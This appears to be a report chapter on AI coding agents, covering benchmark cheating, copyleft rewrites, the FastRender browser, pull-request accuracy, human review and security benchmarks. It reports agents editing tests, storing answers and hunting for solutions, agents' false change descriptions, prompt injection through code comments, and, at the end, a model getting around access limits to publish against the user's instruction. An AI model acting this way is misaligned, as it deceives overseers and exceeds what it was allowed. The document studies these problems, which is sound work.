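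**Inspecting trajectories**, the records of what the agent did, can catch what the other two miss. The US standards agency NIST reports that government evaluators searched their transcripts and found agents consulting newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a trajectory for every successful run. An agent judges each trajectory, and runs that used a solution from the internet score zero.

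*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge detected cheating very well in clear cases, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. It studied agents that stored the expected answers or edited the test files. Both actions are easier to define as cheating than reading a library's source, which may explain why ProgramBench's judges agreed less often.

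Newer models may need closer inspection. Ehrenberg looked for signs that agents recognised a task as a benchmark, such as references to hidden tests, and found them in 49% of Claude Fable 5's runs, compared with 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. These signs tended to accompany searches for an existing solution. The Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard now excludes 12 of its 100 tasks because at least one agent cheated successfully on each.

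### Rewriting code that is already there

In 2006, Mark Pilgrim published the original version of chardet, a Python library that detects a file's text encoding. He used the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone use and change a program on condition that derived works keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained the library since 2012, rewrote it with Claude Code and released the rewrite as version 7.0.0 in March 2026 under the MIT licence, which has no such condition.

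Pilgrim objected that people who had worked with the old code could not free the new version from its licence. Blanchard replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found a maximum similarity of only 1.29% between the two versions.

JPlag converts each program into a series of symbols for its grammatical parts, ignoring names, comments and layout. It then finds runs of symbols that appear in both programs and reports how much of the code they cover. An agent that only renames every variable in confget still gets a score of 100%. But few long runs will match if the agent divides the work differently among new functions, even if it read every line of the original while doing so.

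Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, measured how low the similarity score can go when the agent was known to have the original code. They chose six copyleft Python projects with 911 to 9,951 lines. For each project, an operator opened a copy, pasted in a request to rewrite it, and had the agent repair the result until it passed five or six behavioural checks. The operator never edited the code.

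Fifteen runs compared five agents and three prompts on one project. The median similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for new names in the same layout, and 22% when it asked for a new architecture. All 15 passed the checks, after a median of 18 minutes of rewriting and 15 of repair. The other 54 runs used the new-architecture prompt, with three agents making three attempts at each project:

| Project | Lowest similarity | Median | Highest |
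|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% |
| algo (private network setup) | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% |
| PDFMathTranslate (document translation) | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| heretic (removing a model's refusals) | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% |
| agenticSeek (local AI agent) | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| ChatTTS (speech generation) | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% |

Forty-two of the 54 rewrites scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the checks. The checks ran only 20% to 58% of each original's lines, so the rewrites may have lost some behaviour.

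The score also varied widely between runs with the same set-up. Three attempts at algo with the same Claude model and prompt scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between such repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance in scores, while the choice of agent accounted for only 0.1%.

This makes it easy to select a good result. If each run has a 78% chance (42 out of 54) of scoring below 25%, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of three independent runs will do so. In the study, all 18 combinations of project and agent had at least one such run. If someone publishes only the lowest score, readers can't know about the others.

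### Why low similarity does not show independence

JPlag measured up to 10.5% similarity between rewrites of different projects. Twenty-two of the 54 rewrites were no more similar than that to their own originals, so JPlag could not distinguish them from unrelated code.

Chardet's 1.29% is lower than any score in the study. But Moumoula and colleagues averaged JPlag's two directions of comparison, and Blanchard's figure may have been calculated differently. Chardet also depends much more on its own algorithms than most of the study's projects do. Although the study can't show how Blanchard's version came about, it shows that very low scores are possible with the original at hand.

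High scores are more informative. The 80.4% for heretic arose partly because files from the original were still in the folder.

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for subtler traces of copying, such as shared outside libraries and distinctive text, numbers and settings. The rewrites kept 54% of their original's outside libraries, compared with 10% for unrelated projects. This overlap is not necessarily a sign of copying, because programs that do the same task often need the same libraries. Any face-swapping program, for example, is likely to use the same few image libraries, whoever writes it.

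To test this, one of the researchers wrote a new version of each project from a description of its features, without copying the code. These versions also used 54% of the originals' outside libraries. They contained 49.7% of the distinctive details, compared with 44.5% for the agents' rewrites, so neither trace distinguished the researcher's versions from the agents'.

This comparison is much weaker than the rest of the study. One person wrote all the new versions, only one per project, having read the originals, and later expanded them after seeing early results. The new versions also had to score 0% on JPlag, which may have ruled out natural choices. Better controls might reveal a trace that does distinguish copies. The finding about low similarity scores doesn't depend on the new versions.

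### The licence question

No court appears to have decided whether an agent's rewrite of copyleft code must keep the original licence. The nearest precedent is a 1992 American case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which concerned a "clean-room" rewrite, where one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code writes the new program. The court held that the rewrite did not infringe. It compared the programs only after excluding elements needed for efficiency or required by outside constraints.

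A coding agent that can open the original doesn't have this separation. Even without access, its model may have trained on the code.

Other recent rulings address neighbouring questions:

- **Training on protected work.** By July 2026, US district courts had issued three summary judgments on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026). These concern what a developer may do with existing work, and don't settle who owns a particular output.
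- **Code that a model reproduces.** In a case about GitHub Copilot, a judge dismissed claims under a law against removing copyright information but let claims for breach of open-source licences proceed, as the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* explains. The Decoder's *Court ruling suggests AI systems may be in the clear* adds that the judge cited a study in which Copilot rarely reproduced memorised code in ordinary use. That reasoning may not help someone who gave an agent the original.
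- **Copyright in the output.** In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a refusal to register an AI-generated image. Open-source licences rely on copyright, so many developers worried about the effect on theirs. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, considers the case too narrow to have serious implications for free software.

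Chardet's new licence has practical benefits. Meeker recounts in *The Chardet Controversy* that the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015. But anyone who distributes the new version has to deal with the unresolved question. On a mailing list for the Linux distribution Fedora, one contributor noted that Fedora could keep version 6.0.0 for quite a while instead of deciding immediately.

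An owner who wants to change a copyleft licence can ask all the copyright holders to agree. Otherwise, a clean-room arrangement is safer than relying on a similarity score. For confget, one agent could read the source and write a specification, and another could build the new version in a container that never held the original. Moumoula and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, logs and folder contents as evidence of the separation. They also think the owner should disclose that the second agent's model may have seen the original in training.

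## Reconstructing how the project was built

Two agents can produce similar programs in very different ways. In ProgramBench runs from spring 2026, the largest single edit supplied a median 44% of the final code for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nearly all of it for GPT-5.4. The researchers could measure this because they had a complete record of each session. Often only the finished repository and the agents' own accounts of their work are available, and these are easy to misread. For example, the repository for FastRender, a browser that the company Cursor announced in January 2026, contains 3.16 million lines of Rust, but the published estimates suggest that agents wrote only about a third to a half of them.

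### The records and what they can prove

Someone investigating a project can work through five steps:

| Step | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Count lines by origin | Which files match a published library, and how much code remains | Who wrote the remaining code |
| Read the commit history | What each saved version contained, and whether it builds | Who made a change, since anyone can set the name and date on a commit |
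| Replay the trajectory | Which edits produced each file, and in what order | Whether the model remembered the code, or what happened outside the recorded session |
| Map the finished structure | How the code is divided, and which parts depend on which | Whether a person or an agent designed it |
| Compare the documents with the code | Which statements are true of the current code | Whether the reasons they give are the real ones |

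The trajectory is the most informative record of how the project was built, so it is worth saving for every run, along with the prompt and the contents of the starting folder.

### Counting lines by origin

Many repositories contain code that nobody wrote for the project. Developers often copy a library's source into their own repository, which they call vendoring. Other lines may come from code generators or hold test data (fixtures). Suppose a later version of confget has 10,000 lines of Go:

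| Origin | How to recognise it | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Vendored TOML library | Identical to the published release | 6,000 |
| Agents' changes to that library | Different from the published release | 200 |
| Test fixtures | Only the tests load them | 1,500 |
| Generated code | A header names the generator | 800 |
| Agents' abandoned experiments | Neither the program nor its tests use them | 500 |
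| Code and tests written for confget | Everything else | 1,000 |

The agents wrote 1,200 lines of the working project, or 12% of the total. Some of those lines may still be copied or memorized, so they need the checks in the previous section.

Folder names don't reliably show who wrote the code inside. FastRender's agents wrote a JavaScript engine called ecma-rs, but Willison found it in the `vendor` folder, where most people would expect outside code. The agents also edited their vendored copy of Taffy, a page-layout library. Counting those edits would require comparing the copy with the release it came from.

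Agents can also write far more lines than they leave in the codebase. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, the Cursor engineer behind FastRender, describes another project in which agents added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000, a net gain of 73,000.

### FastRender's 3.16 million lines

Published figures for FastRender differ by a factor of three:

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
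|---|---|---|
| Lin, January 2026 | Over 1 million | Code that agents wrote in close to a week |
| Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, April 2026 | About 1.3 million | Code that agents produced in six days |
| Willison, January 2026 | About 1.6 million | Rust code that the agents produced |
| Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, January 2026 | Over 3 million | "Lines of code across thousands of files" |
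| Buntz, April 2026 | 3.16 million | All 5,732 Rust files in the repository |

The largest figure comes from *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026). Buntz notes that this figure includes vendored libraries, test fixtures, the agents' scratch folders and generated documentation. The 1.6 million estimate appears in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026).

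Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by origin, but the available estimates give a rough range for the agents' share. If the agents wrote 1.6 million lines, their share is 51%, and about 1.56 million lines came from elsewhere. Their share is 41% using Topoleski's figure and at least 32% using Lin's. The estimates come from different dates and may follow different counting rules, so the true share could fall outside this range. A reliable answer would require sorting the files of a single version by origin, as in the confget example.

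The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much work the agents did. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) equates the codebase to about 110 person-years of Rust development. The company credits the agents with over 3 million lines but does not say whether its estimate excludes vendored code. If the estimate includes that code, it counts work that other people had already done.

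### Was the browser built "from scratch"?

In Lin's first system, agents claimed tasks through a shared file with locks, but twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have. In the later system, planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. About 2,000 agents were running at the busiest time, according to the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

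Lin supplied the goal, copies of the web standards, and a way for the agents to compare screenshots with a correct image. He could stop a run but not change its instructions partway through. The agents chose almost all the outside libraries because Lin had not specified which parts they should write themselves.

Truell claimed that the rendering engine was "from-scratch" and listed its parts. nindalf, a commenter on Hacker News, compared this with the project's list of dependencies. Together with Lin's interview, it shows that existing libraries did at least some of the work in every part:

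| Part that Truell listed | Existing library |
|---|---|
| Reading HTML | html5ever |
| Applying CSS styles | cssparser, which reads the style rules |
| Page layout | Taffy, for two of the layout methods |
| Text shaping (choosing and placing letter forms) | HarfBuzz |
| Painting | Skia |
| Custom JavaScript engine | QuickJS, alongside the unfinished ecma-rs |

One agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap because it needed a JavaScript engine before the others had finished theirs. JavaScript was off when Lin demonstrated the browser because an agent had decided to disable it.

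nindalf concluded that FastRender was essentially Servo, an open-source browser engine that began at Mozilla. That goes too far. The html5ever and cssparser libraries do come from the Servo project, but they only read HTML and CSS, and an engine has to do much more. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries and had not copied another engine.

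Terzian criticized the design. He called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought it could never support a real web engine. He supports using AI to build one, but with people involved at every level and agents adding features that follow patterns experts have approved.

Software Improvement Group reached a similar conclusion, scoring FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The company estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. It sells the tool that produced these scores, but it also applies that tool to thousands of other systems.

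Lin intended FastRender as a way to study how large groups of agents work together, not as a usable product. It could display Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and with some errors. Blogger Stefan Todoran, whom Software Improvement Group quotes, also noticed that the agents' planning documents used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides. Saying that FastRender was built "from scratch" considerably overstates what was done. A fair description would be a new browser engine that relies on existing libraries and was written with web standards and other browsers for reference.

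A smaller browser comes closer to the literal meaning. The blogger embedding-shapes, irritated by the publicity around FastRender, spent three days directing a single Codex agent, which wrote a browser in 20,000 lines of Rust. It displays HTML and CSS without outside Rust libraries, though it uses the operating system to draw images and text. By Willison's estimate, FastRender's code is 80 times as long. The two browsers have not been run on the same test, so it is unclear how much more FastRender can do with the extra code.

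### Reading the commit history

A commit is a saved set of changes, usually with a message, a date and an author's name. In git, `git log --diff-filter=A -- toml.go` finds the commit that added the file, and `git blame toml.go` shows the last commit that changed each line. Neither command shows what an agent did between commits, so an agent that works for six hours and commits once leaves the same history as one that copies in a finished program.

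Building the versions in the commit history also shows which ones worked. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes tried to compile FastRender two days after Cursor's announcement and got 34 errors. The blogger found that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Recent pull requests had been merged while the project's automatic checks were failing. The blogger suspected that the browser had never compiled.

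The first finding is strong evidence about the version Cursor had published, but the commit history does not fully support the suspicion. FastRender has nearly 30,000 commits, and Lin believes that the agents made thousands an hour at their busiest. At 1,000 an hour, the last 100 commits would cover six minutes. Lin also said that the system deliberately tolerated small errors, because making every commit compile would have slowed the agents down. Cursor later added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running.

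Building every 300th commit would also take about 100 builds but would cover the whole project. The results would show whether FastRender compiled regularly and might clarify how it began. Lin told Willison that the vendored copy of Taffy dated from before the project was a full browser, so the week-long run may have started with existing code. The commits from just before the run would show whether it did.

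### Replaying the trajectory

A trajectory can fill the gaps between commits. Yang and colleagues used ProgramBench trajectories to reconstruct each project as it grew:

1. Start with the files that the agent received.
2. Go through the recorded commands in order and rerun those that create, change or delete files.
3. Save a copy of the files, called a snapshot, after each of the agent's turns.
4. Count the lines of code in each snapshot and plot them against progress through the session.

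For confget, the result might be:

| Turn | What the agent did | Lines in the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Created main.go | 40 |
| 5 | Created settings.go | 160 |
| 6 | Ran the program | 160 |
| 9 | Added the error for duplicate settings | 180 |
| 12 | Handled an empty file | 200 |

The largest edit, in turn 5, added 120 of the final 200 lines, or 60%. These are the corresponding medians for four models, with other measures of how they worked:

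| Model, spring 2026 | Share of final code from the largest edit | Commands per run (median) | Changes to existing files per run (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 868 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 92 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 157 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% or 100% | 17 | 1.2 |

(Yang and colleagues give both figures for GPT-5.4, in different parts of the paper.)

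Sonnet and Gemini usually added code steadily, while GPT-5.4 wrote almost all of its code in one early turn. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT-5.4 never changed an existing file, so it is unlikely to have tested and corrected its code in those runs. But building gradually did not guarantee a better program. Opus 4.7 made fewer and larger edits than Sonnet and scored higher.

All these runs used mini-SWE-agent, and a harness with a dedicated editing tool might encourage smaller changes.

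A replay can also miss changes. If the agent runs a script that writes 50 files, the replay will miss them unless someone recognises that the script changes files and includes it. A script that downloads something may produce a different result the second time. An investigator can check for such problems by comparing the last snapshot with the project that the agent submitted. If the two differ, the replay is incomplete.

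Nobody appears to have published growth curves for the models of autumn 2026. A larger study could be done with the public records from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which now include complete trajectories for 12 models, compared with nine in the original paper.

### Comparing the structure with human code

The map-making tools described earlier can show how a finished project is organised. Besides length, Yang and colleagues compared the files, folders and functions of agents' programs with those of the originals, using only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. These are the medians:

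| | Agents' programs | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,173 | 3,068 |
| Files | 3 | 15 |
| Deepest level of folders | 1 | 2 |

The agents' programs were shorter than the originals in 85% of these runs. The agents also divided the code into far fewer functions:

| Model | Functions, agent's program | Functions, original | Average lines per function, agent's program | Average lines per function, original |
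|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 | 133 | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 182 | 35 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 63 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 88 | 26 | 24 |

The originals differ between rows because each model passed the 75% mark on different programs.

Some of the difference in length probably comes from missing features, since a program could fail a quarter of its tests and still qualify. Language may also contribute, because agents often chose Python, while nearly all the originals are in languages such as Rust, Go and C, which often need more lines for the same task. The comparison also covers only about one run in nine, mostly on smaller programs. A better comparison would use programs that pass every test and are in the same language as the original.

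These results also describe spring 2026 models. The single-file program from Lyu and colleagues' delta run is some newer evidence that models still tend to use very few files. However, the team of agents on the same task used many files, so the way people organise the work also affects the structure.

A program's structure is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or an agent wrote it. People also write single-file programs, and agents can produce a conventional layout if they have one to follow. For example, agents wrote most of Bun's Rust version, which kept the architecture of the original.

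### Whether agents describe their changes accurately

An agent's description of a change is often the quickest way to understand it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) checked 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 (1.7%).

A formula scores each pull request from 0 to 1 on how well its description matches the change. The score depends on whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned (40%), whether the length of the description suits the size of the change (30%), and whether the description's wording fits the type of task (30%). A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

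Suppose an agent describes a change to confget as "Report duplicate settings as an error and add tests" but doesn't touch any test files. If the file part scores 0 and the others get full marks, the total is 0.60, and the formula flags the change. But if the agent does add tests and the code still prints the first value, all three parts could get full marks even though the description is false.

The 1.7% therefore covers only fairly obvious mismatches, and the formula misses many of those. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The formula found 55% of the misleading descriptions in that sample, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were misleading.

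The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The Claude Code figure is based on only two flagged pull requests out of 220.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 descriptions they had judged partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4%, the agent claimed a change it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or unfinished text. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the false claims may be plans for work the agent never finished.

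The descriptions of accepted changes matter most when reconstructing a project. Projects accepted only 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest, so 115 of the 18,397 accepted changes (about 0.6%) had flagged descriptions. Obvious mismatches are therefore rare among accepted changes, but the study can't show how common subtle errors are.

Two other studies used language models to compare texts by meaning. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), the average similarity between descriptions and code changes was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits better, but people were better at summarising a whole pull request. It compared those summaries with the commit messages instead of the code, which may explain why people did better on them.

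A description with high similarity can still be false. "Duplicate settings cause an error" and "duplicate settings no longer cause an error" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. An investigator can check such a claim by running the new tests on the code from before the change. A test for the duplicate-settings error should fail on the old version and pass on the new one.

There is much less evidence about longer documents. The model-written design documents in Sas and colleagues' experiment got middling to poor ratings for accuracy, but an agent that has just written the code might do better. Even an accurate document can become outdated, as Xu and Wu's work on instruction files shows.

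Many statements in a document are easy to check. An investigator can follow the README's instructions in a clean container, search the code for every file and function the document names, and compare its account of the architecture with a dependency map. An agent's reasons for a decision are harder to verify. The trajectory may show that the agent tried one library, got an error and switched to another, which would support its explanation. If it chose a library without trying alternatives, its own explanation may be the only evidence.

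## Deciding what people must review before release

Agents now write code faster than people can read it, so teams have to choose what people will check. At one software company, the number of pull requests per developer doubled in about a year, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Ordinary tests do not make up for missing review. On a security benchmark from October 2026, five of six agents wrote working code for about 90% of tasks, but none wrote code that was both working and secure for more than about 25%.

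### More code than people can read

Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. At a guessed rate of 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need more than eight working weeks to read it once.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the monthly average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

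AI tools probably don't account for all of that. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted the tools with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were therefore about 310 in April 2026. Applying the study's approximate review rates to those numbers gives:

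| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers reviewed much of the rest, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

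The company's measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But these measures miss unnoticed security holes, which lead to no reversal or fix, and code that is merely hard to maintain.

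*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts produced most of the gap. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull requests, so reviewers may be paying less attention to code written by people too.

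### How much of the extra code reaches users

Review is one of several human steps between writing code and having a product people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

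The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. Interactive agents alone increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

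Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an economic model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Suppose code *c* and human work *h* both start at 1 and matter equally. The output of a stage is then:

((*c*<sup>−3</sup> + *h*<sup>−3</sup>) / 2)<sup>−1/3</sup>

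The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both the code and the human work doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling whenever the amount of human work is fixed.

New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where agents could be more useful.

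If several human stages limit output, removing code review would help only until the next stage became the bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide what the product should do, try it out and find users for it.

### The argument for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace people as the standard reviewers of code. He presents no new experiment, but draws three arguments from earlier research:

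1. **Agents can serve every purpose of review.** Reviewers are supposed to find defects, enforce conventions, pass on knowledge and keep the team informed. Studies at Microsoft found that their comments mostly concern style, small improvements and questions about intent, and seldom catch deep errors. An agent can read the whole project, run the tests and write an explanation for the team.
2. **Human review of agents' code gives false reassurance.** Agents write plausible code in large quantities. A busy reviewer sees that it looks right and passes the tests, and approves it.
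3. **Human review costs too much.** Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and changes often wait more than a day for a response.

At He and colleagues' company, approvals without a comment nearly tripled. This fits the second argument, although some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

The evidence for the first argument is weaker. Monperrus cites the rise in the share of SWE-bench bugs that agents can fix, from about 1.7% to more than 70% by late 2025. Someone has already found and described each bug in that benchmark, whereas a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported.

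Benchmarks differ widely on what share of known defects AI reviewers catch. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best reviewers caught about a third. Of the comments Google's Gemini Code Assist made, 78.0% were useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the defects, so a team could easily be pleased with a reviewer that misses most of them. The two open systems in that test could not run the code, which a reviewing agent normally can. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) lists results from other benchmarks: 20% to 32% for single tools, 41.5% for four tools together, and 73% to 77% for the best tool on a third benchmark.

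Using several different reviewers, as Monperrus recommends, seems to help. Finding out whether human reviewers would do better requires scoring them on the same defects.

Monperrus also keeps people more involved than his title suggests, since they would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. He acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to a reviewing agent in a code comment, and that there is no complete defence against this.

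The main weakness in his scheme is how it selects changes for human review. Agents would pass on changes that cross a set risk threshold or that they are uncertain about. But an agent that doesn't recognise a vulnerability has no reason to be uncertain, so people need to set the threshold in advance, using easily checked criteria such as which files a change touches.

### The argument that people must understand the design

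Opponents of this view worry about what happens when nobody understands the program. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) distinguishes cognitive debt, the decline in a team's shared understanding of its system, from intent debt, the loss of recorded goals and reasons, which agents need as much as people do.

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers said they had accepted code because it worked, even though they couldn't explain it. When a bug appeared later, one team had an agent fix it and relied on regression tests to check the repair. The interviews don't show how often this goes wrong. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble maintaining code that other people had written with AI help than code written without it. That is encouraging, but a person took part in writing that code, so the result may not apply to a project that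 nobody has read.

The more convincing evidence concerns knowledge that isn't in the repository. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* tested three AI reviewers on changes to agents' instruction files. Even with access to the whole repository, they raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did somewhat better on outdated statements, at 6% to 7%, because they could compare those with the code. They missed concerns that depended on what developers knew from experience.

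This measure favours people, because it gives an AI reviewer no credit for a problem that the human reviewers missed. Still, a reviewer can't check a change against a requirement that nobody has written down. For example, a reviewer couldn't learn from confget's code alone that the finance team's settings are confidential.

The evidence supports having agents look for errors that are visible in the code, while people decide and check what the program is for, who may use it and what it must never do. Neither side has shown that a person should read every line.

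### What functional tests miss

A functional test checks that a program does what its users want, while a security test checks that an attacker can't make it do something else. Suppose confget has grown into a server that sends settings to other programs. It may return 8080 for `port` every time and still let a visitor read a file outside the settings folder. A functional test would probably miss this flaw, because ordinary users don't need to request such files.

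In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents avoid such flaws. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed code at three scales: the vulnerable functions, whole files, and a source tree of up to roughly 8,000 lines. This gave 450 tasks in seven languages. Each specification described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked the code's behaviour and attacked the running program.

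Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, the highest share, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rewrite a Java file that imports archives of YAML, a text format for data. It compiled the code, wrote 33 checks of its own, and used them to find and fix a bug with corrupt archives. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file choose what kinds of Java object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

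Success depended heavily on the kind of weakness:

| Kind of weakness | What a secure program must do | Attempts both working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for the data | 34.3% |
| Injection | Keep a user's text from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Check who may perform each action | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact addresses that an attacker chooses | 2.4% |
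| Information exposure | Leave private data out of its responses | 0.7% |

A good programmer checks memory limits out of habit. The last two rows depend on a policy, such as which data is private, that the specifications did not state. Wu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined result from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working features. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1 points, and the sentence hardly helped any of the four models tested with it to protect private data or refuse dangerous addresses. The sentence is worth including, but a list of who may see and do what should help more with those two weaknesses.

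Every task comes from a place where a real project had a vulnerability, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so the 25.1% does not mean that three quarters of agents' programs are insecure. Some of the researchers work on Qwen, which was one of the tested models and also helped write the tests and specifications, though it scored in the middle of the group. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

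Results are higher on BaxBench, which asks for complete server applications from scratch. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a baseline run in which 26 of 28 applications worked and 17 of them were also secure. Attacks therefore succeeded against about a third of the applications that a customer would have accepted after functional tests.

In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, every model did at least as well on security when it rebuilt a source tree, which meant writing more of the program, as when it filled in a function. One possible reason is that the code around a missing function leads the agent to recreate the original flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined result on source trees was nearly a third.

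### Vulnerabilities in the starting code

A seed codebase can have the same effect. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two versions of a repository. Similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

On 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, the insecure version lowered the share of secure results by an average of 35.4 percentage points. All five models did worse, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new server application beside unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications there, insecure ones lowered the share of secure results by 3.4 points and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

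Asking agents to follow the existing style made the copying worse in both directions. Warning them about bugs in the existing code reduced the copying but did not end it. A seed codebase is therefore worth reviewing for security before the build starts, while there is still little code to check.

Sun and colleagues also asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This supports Monperrus's proposal to a degree, since an agent can often find flaws in review that it missed when writing the code. But the agents still missed the flaw in about 30% of cases, and because all of the code was vulnerable, the test did not measure how often they would raise false alarms about secure code.

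### Watching what the agent does

Some of an agent's mistakes don't show up in the finished code. It might delete somebody's data, publish a private file or run up a large bill while writing a good program.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused internal access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, the user had told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the project's instructions called for a public submission. The model got past the limits on outside access and made the submission.

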